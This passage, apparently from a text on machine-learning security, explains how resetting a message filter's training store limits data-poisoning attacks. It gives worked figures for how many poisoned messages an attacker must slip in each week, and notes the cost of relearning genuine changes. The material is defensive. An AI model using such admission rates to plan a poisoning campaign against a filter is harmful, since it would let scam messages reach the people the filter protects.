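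Resets also limit the time an attacker has to accumulate poisoned messages. Without resets, if a filter replaces 5% of its store each week, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned messages in the store at once must get 12 or 13 admitted every week, as in the earlier example. If the operator resets the store every ten weeks, the attacker must get about 31 admitted every week and reaches 250 just before the next reset. For a neural network, the operator must reset the model's parameters as well as the store.

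The drawback of resetting is that the filter has to relearn every genuine change. Ten weeks after a reset, about 60% of the store would still be original messages. If a bank had redesigned its notices since those messages were collected, the filter might block the notices again after each reset until enough new examples had entered the store. The operator could avoid this by resetting to a more recent copy, but would first have to check that copy with independent labels.
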